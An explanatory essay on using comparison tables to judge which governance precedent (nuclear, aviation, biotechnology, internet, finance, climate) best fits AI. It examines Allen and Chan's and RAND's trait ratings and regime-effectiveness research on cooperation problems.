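# Scoring AI against rival governance precedents with comparison tables

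## The six precedents and how a comparison table works

Few governments have much experience of regulating artificial intelligence (AI), so people who propose rules for it usually take an earlier technology or global problem, called a precedent, as a guide. Some say AI should be regulated like nuclear power or aircraft, while others say governments should leave it alone, as they largely did with the early internet. A comparison table, or feature matrix, rates several precedents, and usually AI as well, on the same list of properties, so that readers can see where a supposed similarity holds and where it fails.

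In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies published plans for regulation, each using a different body as its main model, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, preferred the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Sam Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but he also named aviation rules and financial standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Claims Journal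 (2026) reported that the Trump administration was by then considering a FINRA-like regulator of its own.

Others favor different precedents. Senator Ted Cruz, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, praised President Clinton's light-touch approach to the internet. Some want an "IPCC for AI", modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy together as the standard of accountability, in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). To choose among these precedents, a policymaker needs to know what each body controls and how, and the acronyms reveal little of that.

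### The six precedents

Nuclear governance depends on controlling the material a bomb needs, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Acquiring it is the hardest step in making a weapon, according to a chapter in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which require them to declare their material and let IAEA inspectors check that none is missing. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Coverage is uneven because the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspectors only for particular items and sites.

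Climate change has no inspectorate of that kind. The IPCC, founded in 1988, assesses published research rather than doing its own, and government delegates approve its summaries line by line. Emissions fall under the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country writes its own pledge, reports on it and submits a new one every five years. There is no penalty for missing a pledge. AI already has something close to the IPCC. The United Nations (2026) announced that a panel of 40 scientists and experts had issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and would follow it with a comprehensive one in 2027. The panel's members serve independently of any government, whereas governments themselves approve the IPCC's summaries. That approval takes time to get, but it makes the summaries awkward for governments to disown later.

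An aircraft maker must show that a design is safe before an airline may carry passengers in it. National authorities certify aircraft. In the United States, the FAA approves the design, the production line and each individual aircraft, and it can ground a fleet later. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 convention, sets the minimum standards that allow one country to accept another's certificates. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsu Özcan found much the same division of labour in nuclear energy, food and medicines, where a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable and the developer must show that the product is safe enough.

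Biotechnology has two regimes, or sets of agreed rules and bodies that each govern one issue. One grew out of a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They recommended containment rules that became the basis for official guidelines in June 1976. Those guidelines covered only researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held months of public meetings and passed a stricter ordinance in February 1977. Admirers of Asilomar tend to leave this out, but *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, covers it at length. The other regime is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors.

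The early internet had more governance than its reputation suggests, but engineers did most of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of volunteers, publishes the technical standards computers use to exchange data, and companies adopt them because products that don't follow them will not connect. Governments mostly held back. Clinton's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce stated that "The private sector should lead", according to Lawfare, and Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from liability for much of what their users post. Politicians who cite the internet as a precedent usually mean this government restraint, not the standards bodies.

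Finance, finally, works through supervision. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that first met in the 1970s, agrees how much capital a bank should hold against losses. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules, and national supervisors then examine the banks. FINRA, by contrast, is a domestic U.S. body for brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that the AI industry and the administration could soon converge on the FINRA version, so a table with a single "finance" column would leave out the distinction between Basel and FINRA, which is central to the current American debate.

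### The parts of a table

The first step is choosing the cases. This choice affects the result more than it appears to, because nobody can use a table to pick a precedent that its maker left out. Medicine, for example, is on Guterres's and Amodei's lists but not among the usual six. Each case also needs a defined scope, since "nuclear" may mean warheads or power stations, and "biotechnology" may mean the 1976 guidelines or the weapons ban, two instruments with little in common.

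Next come the dimensions, the properties on which the maker rates every case, and then the scores, which may be words, a yes or no, or numbers. A comparison that BlueDot Impact excerpts, from a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of early attempts at international nuclear control, can serve as a small example. Their remarks, sorted under six common dimensions, look like this:

| Dimension | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI |
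|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments | Harder to check from outside |
| Chokepoints | Supply chain easier to control without much harm to industry | Supply chain harder to control |
| State or private control | States ran it and paid for it | Mainly private firms |
| Pace | Rapidly developing science | Rapidly developing science |
| Diffusion | A few locations | In use worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
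| Type of harm | Danger easy to grasp | Accident risks subtler and more dependent on theory |

The nuclear precedent fails on a simple count of rows, five to one, but Zaidi and Dafoe still call it a particularly promising case to study. They are interested in how governments that are competing with each other respond to a technology that many people regard as a threat to human existence. They find the two cases alike in both the competition and the perceived threat, and the grid above has no row for either.

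A full table does openly what Zaidi and Dafoe do informally, giving each dimension a weight based on how much it counts. An aggregation rule then turns the scores into one result. The rule may be a weighted sum, in which strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another, or a veto, in which a single bad score, such as for having no means of verification, rules out a precedent whatever its other merits. The result is the verdict, which may be that none of the precedents is close. Many published tables stop at the scores and leave readers to do the weighing themselves.

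### What the six dimensions measure

Verifiability is how well an outside party can tell whether a rule is being kept. Nuclear inspectors measure it partly by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the making of a bomb cannot be ruled out. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A second measure, "detection time", is the longest interval that may pass between the diversion of such an amount and its discovery, according to the glossary edition on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. An observer can assess any other case by how large a breach inspectors could miss and for how long. AI has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. SiliconANGLE observes that inspectors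 can walk round an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while companies train AI models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

A chokepoint is a scarce input, made or held by few, through which someone can control a technology. An analyst can identify one by counting the suppliers and estimating how long a newcomer would need to replace them. Fissile material is the standard example. Recombinant DNA research had no equivalent, because it needed only benchtop apparatus in ordinary city laboratories, whereas the wartime bomb project had used remote secret sites. For AI, the candidate is compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

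State or private control seems the easiest dimension to score, from ownership and budgets, though a score of "private" for AI needs a note on what the state can make the owners do. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, which Congress loosened in 1954. AI companies are private, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for a time.

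Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors, and counting the actors that have it is a fair way to measure it. Nine states had nuclear weapons as of 2023. In 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 states might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964.

Pace is harder to score, because it can mean how fast a technology improves or how fast it spreads. Physicists had the first sign of fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, less than seven years later. The spread to nine states then took about six decades. A table that scores nuclear technology as "fast" and another that scores it as "slow" may therefore both be right. Amodei is describing improvement when he writes that AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a table uses pace to mean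 the speed of spread, the pace row overlaps with the diffusion row, and the same fact is counted twice.

Type of harm is a category, so a scale from one to five can't rank a nuclear war, a plane crash, a slowly warming atmosphere and a run on the banks. If a table's maker numbers the categories anyway and averages them with the other rows, the result is meaningless. The maker can instead either record only whether the types match or split the row into attributes that can be ranked, such as the number of people at risk, whether the damage crosses borders and whether anyone can undo it. Even matching is difficult for AI, because its harms fall into several categories at once. Amodei's proposal alone covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

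A score may also reflect how a technology has been governed, not only the technology itself. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states drew the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses through long political, legal and technical bargaining, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. This challenges the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between the two. If Röhrlich is right, a high score for nuclear verifiability partly reflects what the IAEA achieved over decades, and comparing it with AI's score today means comparing a governed technology with one that governments have hardly begun to govern.

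### Three questions for one table

People use these tables to answer different questions, and much of the disagreement over precedents comes from confusing those questions. The most obvious question is which precedent AI most resembles. A table of scores is suited to answering it, within the limits just described.

How closely AI resembles an earlier technology is a separate question from which form of governance would work for it. Hassabis compares advanced AI with electricity or fire, but proposes a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. He picks FINRA because it combines industry money and expertise with federal oversight, and that arrangement can suit AI even if brokers do not resemble it. Amodei does argue from likeness. He says AI is currently most like cars, airplanes or drugs, so it should have a regulator like the FAA, and that more aggressive rules may be necessary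 if the most powerful systems come to look more like weaponizable nuclear materials. This argument depends on the premise that what worked for the earlier technology worked because of the features it shares with AI, which a likeness score does not establish.

Evidence for such a premise has to come from outcomes, which are hard to interpret. Cruz argues that the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993, that the American economy is now more than 50 per cent larger, and that Europe's heavy-handed regulation of technology companies is a large part of the reason. He names shale oil and gas as the other cause, which has nothing to do with internet policy. Because the two economies also differ in many other ways, comparing them cannot establish how much of the gap is due to either cause.

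A precedent may also show what could go wrong, even if it poorly resembles AI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the *Physical Review*, took it as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. That is a useful warning to anyone who plans to keep research quiet, whether or not AI resembles uranium. A table that ranks precedents by overall similarity would place such a case lower.

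Writers on AI governance take four views of how to use precedents. Some rate technologies on their physical and economic traits, which they expect to determine what kind of control is feasible. Others rate the cooperation problem, especially how much each state would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice. A third group divides AI governance into separate tasks and borrows from a different precedent for each. Sceptics would not score similarity at all, because they doubt that resemblance to an old case is a reason to copy its institutions.

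## The case for rating technologies on their traits

Inspectors can weigh uranium but not a computer program, which anyone with a copy can duplicate in seconds. Writers who favour rating traits think such differences limit what a regulator can do under any treaty or agency. They therefore choose a precedent by comparing traits, which an analyst can assess before any institution exists.

A full table also makes it harder for advocates to cite only the traits that suit them. Somebody who wants an IAEA for AI can point out that both technologies are dangerous and have military as well as civilian uses, but to fill in the row for physical materials, they must name something in AI that inspectors could track as they track uranium. Supporters of light-touch rules must likewise address the row for danger. In 2023, for example, a joint statement published by Mozilla called for openness and broad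 access as the way to reduce AI's harms. Vermeer (2024), of the American research organisation RAND, argued in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that people who want AI governed like the internet would have to explain how that deals with serious risks, and with rival countries that do not share the norms of the internet's builders.

*AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper on AI's cultural effects, uses the term "gestalt analogies" for comparisons that convey a technology's importance without identifying the properties that make the comparison hold. The danger is that a regulator relying on one may apply an old remedy to a technology that works quite differently.

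Academic writers are often more careful than politicians about this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that articles often openly discuss how AI differs from nuclear technology: it is software, it is advancing faster, and private firms dominate it. But these differences do little to help someone choose a governance model until they also know how AI differs from aviation or finance, which a table shows.

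Rating technologies on their traits also narrows disputes. Two people can argue indefinitely about whether AI "is like" nuclear weapons. If they fill in the same grid and find they disagree only about whether anyone can control the hardware, they can turn to the evidence on that smaller question.

### Allen and Chan's ratings of 2017

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan made an early table of this kind for the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). They rated four transformative military technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) on five traits. Destructive potential is the harm the technology could do. Cost is the money an actor needs to obtain it, and complexity is the skill required. Dual-use potential is how far military and civilian users want the same thing. Difficulty of monitoring is how hard it is to find out what others are doing with the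 technology.

A regulator can't simply add up the five ratings, because high destructive potential is a problem, whereas high cost and complexity help by limiting who can acquire a technology. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a helpful combination, since they are enormously destructive but so expensive and difficult to make that few states have them. Allen and Chan rated AI's destructive potential, dual-use potential and difficulty of monitoring high, and thought its cost and complexity could prove low, which they called a possible "worst-case scenario".

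A separate scorecard lists grades for how well the American government managed each of the four earlier technologies. Keeping traits and results apart is good practice. A table that mixes them can make a technology look easy to control merely because somebody did control it, which is close to Röhrlich's complaint about the usual account of nuclear history. With separate tables, a reader can check whether the technologies whose traits made them look hard to control were also the ones the government handled badly. Four cases are too few to answer that with confidence, and the grades depend on whose success is being measured. The Belfer Center report's goals for AI policy begin with preserving American technological leadership, ahead of supporting peaceful use and mitigating catastrophic risk, and a grader in Beijing would be unlikely to put that goal first.

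Nine years later, AI's ratings for destructive potential and dual use have held up best. In 2024, Vermeer wrote that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. Two years later, the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was issued, and Amodei called for a regulator like the FAA. Neither the order nor Amodei's call measures how much harm AI could do, but both suggest that people with access to the systems take a high rating seriously.

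Cost is now the most misleading of the five traits, because a single cell can't show both the cost of developing a model and the cost of using one. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), although better algorithms keep lowering that cost. Using someone else's model costs very little. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) found the same pattern in personal computers, the internet and smartphones: many people can use the tools, far fewer can build them, and only a small fraction do frontier research.

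Complexity splits the same way, and for users it has fallen further than a cautious rating of "potentially low" suggests. If AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei reports, the technology now supplies much of the skill that the complexity rating was supposed to measure.

The split also explains an apparent contradiction between later comparisons. Vermeer says AI, like nuclear technology, has an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise, while Makrehchi says AI has far lower barriers to entry. Vermeer's description fits a company that wants to build a leading model. Makrehchi's fits someone who downloads a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone making a table with a single AI column has to choose between these two cases, and may do so without noticing.

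Monitoring is still difficult, as Allen and Chan expected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that AI has no counterpart to arms inspectors' methods that could detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further, arguing that AI development is fundamentally unverifiable because a developer can train a model covertly and copy it instantly. It adds that nobody can test for a dangerous capability without first building a system that might have it.

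The word "fundamentally" is probably too strong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools one country could use to check another's compliance, and it assumes that the cheats would be sophisticated, well-funded governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. Neither paper proves that inspection would succeed, but they do show that "monitoring" covers two jobs: finding out whether a state is running a large training project and judging whether a finished model is dangerous. Inspectors could conceivably be good at finding projects but poor at judging models, and a single rating would hide that difference.

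Nuclear monitoring also required invention. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside but differed in their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that telling them apart took creative technical work. AI's poor score therefore partly reflects how little work of that kind anyone has done for AI.

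### RAND's table, with AI added

Vermeer's table is simpler. It covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, which he chose largely because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance. For each he answers four questions, picking criteria that one or more of the four cases share. Does the technology pose security or safety risks? Does it have both military and civilian uses? Are the barriers to competing in its development high? And does it depend on physical assets that somebody can control? These are the answers:

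| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use (military and civilian) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers for new competitors | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets somebody can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no column for AI. Vermeer thinks the answers depend on how AI develops, so he gives only three conditional verdicts. If AI poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may be useful. If the risks are minimal, the internet is a better guide, and governments should mostly fund research and leave standards to private bodies. If AI is risky but easy to develop, he warns governments against repeating what they did with encryption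 and suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead.

Adding the missing column for AI shows how these verdicts relate to the grid. If AI is risky and has both military and civilian uses, which few people now dispute, two of its answers are fixed. The other two, on barriers and physical assets, allow four possible versions of AI. The next table counts how many of each version's answers match each precedent's. Every row counts equally, and the internet's "decreasing over time" earns half a point whichever answer AI has.

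| Version of AI | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High barriers, controllable assets | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| High barriers, no controllable assets | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Low barriers, controllable assets | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Low barriers, no controllable assets | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

AI exactly matches nuclear technology if barriers are high and assets are controllable, and encryption if barriers are low and assets are not controllable. In the two mixed cases, no single precedent has the most matches, and three tie when barriers are low but assets are controllable.

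An exact match is limited evidence that two technologies need the same kind of governance. Four yes-or-no questions allow only 16 profiles, so unrelated technologies will often share one. Vermeer notes in a footnote that the traits in his nuclear scenario would also describe automated vehicles, yet nobody proposes a non-proliferation treaty for them. The nuclear comparison must therefore depend on something the grid leaves out, most obviously the scale of the harm, since a "yes" for risk covers both a car crash and a nuclear war.

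The match with encryption is more interesting because it suggests avoiding the earlier approach rather than copying it. Until the 1970s, encryption was largely a government concern. Academics funded by the National Science Foundation then invented public key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for ordinary commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them and tried to get the foundation to stop funding such research. It also warned a professional body that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms-export rules, and the resulting publicity led to congressional hearings. In 1979 the agency changed course and negotiated with universities, which accepted limited security review.

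For roughly two decades, the American government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of the controls. By Vermeer's account, the controls had probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the users who most worried the security agencies could get it anyway. Some evidence suggests that American software firms lost market share. Engineers had also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and in 2023 security researchers were still finding flaws connected with that practice.

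So a precedent can match AI on every row and still be an example of what not to do. If AI is accessible and leaves governments nothing physical to control, the table implies that export controls on software or model weights will work poorly, for the same reasons they did with encryption. How strongly it implies this depends on why encryption policy failed. Vermeer gives two reasons, that governments cannot easily stop the spread of algorithms and software, and that officials pressed on after losing the consent of companies and researchers. The table has a row for physical assets but none for consent. If the loss of consent was the main cause, a government that kept the AI industry's consent might have more success with similar controls.

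Genetic engineering, the precedent Vermeer recommends for this case, matches the same version of AI on only two of four rows. He bases the recommendation on how the governance of genetic engineering turned out. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until the Asilomar meeting had agreed on restrictions, then resumed research under them. Vermeer credits trusted bodies such as the National Academies, which gathered researchers' views and turned them into guidelines. He thinks American institutions that AI developers already trust could do the same.

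This is the weakest of his three verdicts because of the differences he lists himself. Genetic engineering nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, and strict laws govern that work, whereas the AI in this scenario may run on ordinary computers. The biologists of the 1970s were a fairly small community with a narrow, technical question about safety, and they agreed that the risks were real. AI researchers disagree about whether the risks are real, and many who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it.

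Even within biology, shared norms failed when the stakes and the number of people involved grew. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited as embryos, despite national regulations and public warnings from other scientists. Some researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A norm that nearly everyone follows may not be enough for a technology that one person can misuse on a large scale. Vermeer acknowledges that agreement on some AI activities may be impossible.

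Both of the versions of AI that give exact matches arguably exist today. A company training a leading model faces high barriers and needs specialised hardware, which puts it in the nuclear row of the count. Somebody who adapts a downloaded model faces low barriers and uses no asset that a government could readily control, which is the encryption row. Vermeer allows for this when he says that different categories of AI may need different governance, provided that research and development can be separated that way. But a model can quickly move from the nuclear category to the encryption one if its developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A stockpile of plutonium can't change category like this, and neither table has a row for the difference.

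### Biology and software in the two tables

Both tables include a biological technology, but they define it differently. Allen and Chan examined biotechnology as a military technology, including biological weapons, and considered it hard to monitor. Vermeer rates genetic engineering "no" on dual use and "yes" on controllable physical assets. His column deliberately excludes synthetic biology and weapons, and a note to the table explains that it describes policy at the time of Asilomar in 1975. If he had answered "yes" on dual use, which would be easier to defend for a later date, his ratings for genetic engineering would exactly match those for accessible AI that still depends on controllable hardware.

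The remaining disagreement is about who controls the technology. A university safety committee can supervise cell cultures because the researchers show up, declare their experiments and want to keep their funding. An intelligence agency looking for a secret weapons programme gets no such cooperation, and the equipment it hopes to find may be in an ordinary laboratory. A domestic regulator can therefore control biological materials that a foreign one can barely detect. Anyone who copies a biotechnology rating into a table about AI should first decide whether the table is for a national licensing agency or for a treaty.

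*The Tragedy of Productivity*, which compares chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with AI, rates biology differently again. It says that biological weapons, like chemical ones, require observable facilities that leave physical traces. Allen and Chan's view is more convincing, because people may be able to see a facility without being able to tell its purpose. Grouping chemical and biological weapons in one cell makes the problem worse, because only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors who can go inside and check.

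Allen and Chan have one column for digital technology, cyber, while Vermeer has two, the internet and encryption. Vermeer's two columns give opposite answers on risk and on physical assets, so merging them would lose most of what they contain. He answers "no" on the internet's risks because he is judging its early years, when its designers worried about privacy and information security but saw no overt danger to human safety or national security. Allen and Chan include cyber because states use it against one another. The same cables and computers count as harmless in Vermeer's table and as a military technology in Allen and Chan's because the researchers set out to study different things.

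The opposite answers on physical assets are harder to justify, because the internet and encryption are both largely software that runs on hardware. Vermeer explains that governments gained some control over the internet through the equipment that carries it, while encryption consists mainly of knowledge, algorithms and code. Internet traffic has to pass through particular cables and machines, whereas encryption will run on almost any computer. AI could be rated either way, because its end product is a digital file, as with encryption, but producing a leading model currently takes specialised equipment. The answer in AI's fourth row thus depends on whether "physical assets" means the output of development or its inputs. That choice can move AI from nuclear technology towards encryption in the count above, without any change in the technology.

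### Longer lists and newer comparisons

Some comparisons go well beyond four or five traits. An analysis posted on an online forum lists how AI resembles and differs from seven things: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission. It concludes that no precedent would closely match AI across the more than 50 dimensions relevant to governance. Arithmetic supports this conclusion, since fifty yes-or-no questions allow about 1.1 quadrillion profiles, which makes an exact match extremely unlikely. Four questions allow only 16 profiles, so a short table produces matches partly because it covers so few traits.

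A long list of differences can be useful even if nobody counts them. Electricity, like AI, has a wide range of uses, and firms buy both from large suppliers. But electrification mostly replaced one kind of machine power with another and caused little fear of mass unemployment, so the Industrial Revolution is a better guide to AI's effects on work, according to the forum analysis. An advocate who had listed only the similarities would have kept electricity, the wrong precedent for that question.

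Makrehchi uses fewer precedents, each for a different purpose: nuclear technology for irreversible risk, the Industrial Revolution for economic upheaval, and the past fifty years of computing for continuity. Makrehchi compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology, not their physics, and warns that treaties may be too slow for something that spreads as fast as software. The method produces three sets of policies, from safety testing to retraining for workers, rather than choosing one best precedent. It leaves open what to do when the policies conflict.

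Makrehchi's most table-like comparison covers personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI, and records what each automated, who gained access and how quickly it spread. About 10 per cent of the world's population owned a personal computer by the mid-1990s. Around half was online by 2018, and more than 60 per cent had smartphones by 2020. Generative AI reached hundreds of millions of people within one or two years of release, which he calls the fastest adoption in history.

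The conclusion about speed is plausible, but the row mixes units. Three of the entries are shares of the world's population, and the AI entry is a number of users. In a world of eight billion people, 400 million users would be 5 per cent, half the figure for the personal computer. AI still reached its figure in far less time. However, as Makrehchi also observes, each wave builds on the ones before it, and AI spread quickly partly because people already had phones and internet connections. A regulator can use the speed of adoption to predict how soon the next model will reach the public, but it is much less useful for predicting how soon another country could build one.

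*The Tragedy of Productivity* adds a row for a technology's effect on a country's reputation, which neither Allen and Chan nor Vermeer included. Chemical and biological weapons carry strong taboos, and nuclear weapons bring both stigma and prestige. Leading in AI brings prestige, so a government that holds back looks weak. Unlike the cost of a training run, this effect depends on how states regard one another, so it could change even if the technology did not.

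## The case for rating the cooperation problem instead of the technology

Like carbon dioxide, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, are invisible gases that come from ordinary industry and affect every country, whichever one releases them. Yet governments cut CFCs quickly and have achieved far less on carbon dioxide. Physical traits explain part of this difference, because only a limited number of factories made CFCs. But *Intergovernmental Institutions* (Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on environmental treaties, also points to two factors that are not traits of the gas: CFCs had cheap and profitable substitutes, and a powerful country, the United States, wanted an agreement.

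Writers who favour rating the cooperation problem take their dimensions from this kind of research. They rate what each state would gain by breaking an agreement, how well the parties understand the problem, and whether anyone has the power and the will to make the agreement work. "Nuclear technology" is too vague to rate in such a table, because selling reactors and preventing the spread of bombs are different cooperation problems.

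### Malign and benign problems

The central distinction is between benign and malign problems. In a benign problem, the parties want much the same thing and mainly need to coordinate. Once a country's drivers have settled on one side of the road, nobody gains by using the other. In a malign problem, what is best for each party conflicts with what is best for all. Fishing fleets on the high seas would all gain if enough fish survived to breed, but each fleet does best when it keeps fishing and the others hold back.

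The Oslo-Seattle Project, a study of why some international regimes work better than others, turned this into a score. Its coders rated how the parties saw each problem, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). In the later statistical analysis, a problem rated 3 or 4 could gain two more points, one for asymmetry between the parties and one for the way their interests divided them.

The last two variables in the project's model are uncertainty and problem-solving capacity. Uncertainty is how poorly the parties understand the problem. Problem-solving capacity covers the institutions available, the distribution of power and the supply of informal leadership. A regime has more institutional capacity if, for example, a majority can take decisions or its secretariat plays an active part. For the distribution of power, the coders recorded whether "pushers" (states that want action)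 or "laggards" (states that resist it) had the advantage.

### What the two datasets show

Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published the project's results in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). They studied 14 regimes and separated each one's components, and its phases before and after major changes, to obtain 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) report in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one (a probability of 95 per cent) when a high-capacity regime dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign, and one to eight (11 per cent) when a low-capacity regime dealt with a malign and poorly understood one.

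They come from the two ends of a small sample, so they are not reliable forecasts for AI. The pattern behind them is more useful. Malignancy alone mattered less than the researchers had expected, but it did great damage when combined with uncertainty, and good knowledge of a problem softened its effect. A comparison table that includes both variables therefore has to consider them together, because adding two separate scores would hide the harmful combination.

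Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn assembled a larger dataset, the International Regimes Database, for *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). According to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* page, 46 experts coded its 23 regimes. Splitting the regimes into parts and phases gave 92 elements, most of which two experts rated independently on a form with more than 200 variables. The database offers some evidence against the view that states only sign treaties requiring what they would have done anyway. In 52 of 80 instances where states met or exceeded a regime's requirements, the coders judged that the regime had a large effect on the states' behaviour.

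Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared the two datasets in 2011 and found that knowledge was the condition most consistently associated with success. A solid understanding of the problem appeared in all but one of the combinations of conditions that went with good results in the Oslo-Seattle data, and in every such combination in the other database. But it did not guarantee success. Climate change has had a scientific panel since 1988, yet *Regime Effectiveness* (2015), a handbook chapter, called the effectiveness of the UN climate regime "exceedingly low", mainly because the problem is so malign.

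The evidence on power is less consistent. When pushers had the advantage in power, results were better in the Oslo-Seattle data but slightly worse in a first look at the other database. This may be because power matters mostly when interests clash. In the second database, the correlation between pushers' power and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests were least compatible and −0.14 where they largely converged. However, the pattern reversed when Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignancy by the incentive to defect, which is also a reasonable definition. Anyone who includes a row for malignancy in a table needs to state which definition they used.

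The model also leaves a lot unexplained. In the second database, its main variables correctly sorted only 63 per cent of cases by how much the regime had contributed to solving the problem, compared with about half by chance. Adding variables for how demanding and binding the rules were, and how well states complied, raised that to 81 per cent. An institution's design therefore seems to matter as well as the problem it faces, but the two are hard to separate.

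### Why problem and design are hard to separate

States design institutions with the problem in mind, so it is risky to credit the institution with the result. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell 2006) compares the Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-depleting chemicals, with the treaty on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made the chemicals, while millions of people could trade illegally in animals and plants. That difference made the wildlife treaty harder to enforce and also influenced the monitoring and enforcement rules that negotiators wrote into each treaty. If the Montreal Protocol does better, its rules may be the reason, or the small number of factories may explain both the rules and the success.

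The six usual precedents for AI have this fault in an extreme form. They differ in both their problems and their institutions, so comparing them cannot establish that measures such as inspections or licences would work for AI. Mitchell's remedy is to compare agreements that deal with nearly the same problem. States have negotiated eight multilateral agreements on tuna fishing on the high seas, and have tried quotas, minimum fish sizes and closed seasons. The nearest equivalent for AI may be to compare the bans on chemical and biological weapons, since only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors. Even there, the biological weapons ban may lack inspectors partly because biological weapons are harder to inspect.

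Mitchell also objects to a single score for malignancy, because it indicates how hard a problem is but not what kind of institution might help. He would separate problems into three kinds. Coordination problems need little policing. In collaboration problems, such as overfishing, every state both causes the harm and suffers from it, so states tend to write careful monitoring rules and threaten sanctions. In upstream/downstream problems, such as river pollution, one state harms another that cannot retaliate in kind, so rewards are more likely than sanctions. He expects compliance to be best in coordination problems and worst in upstream/downstream problems.

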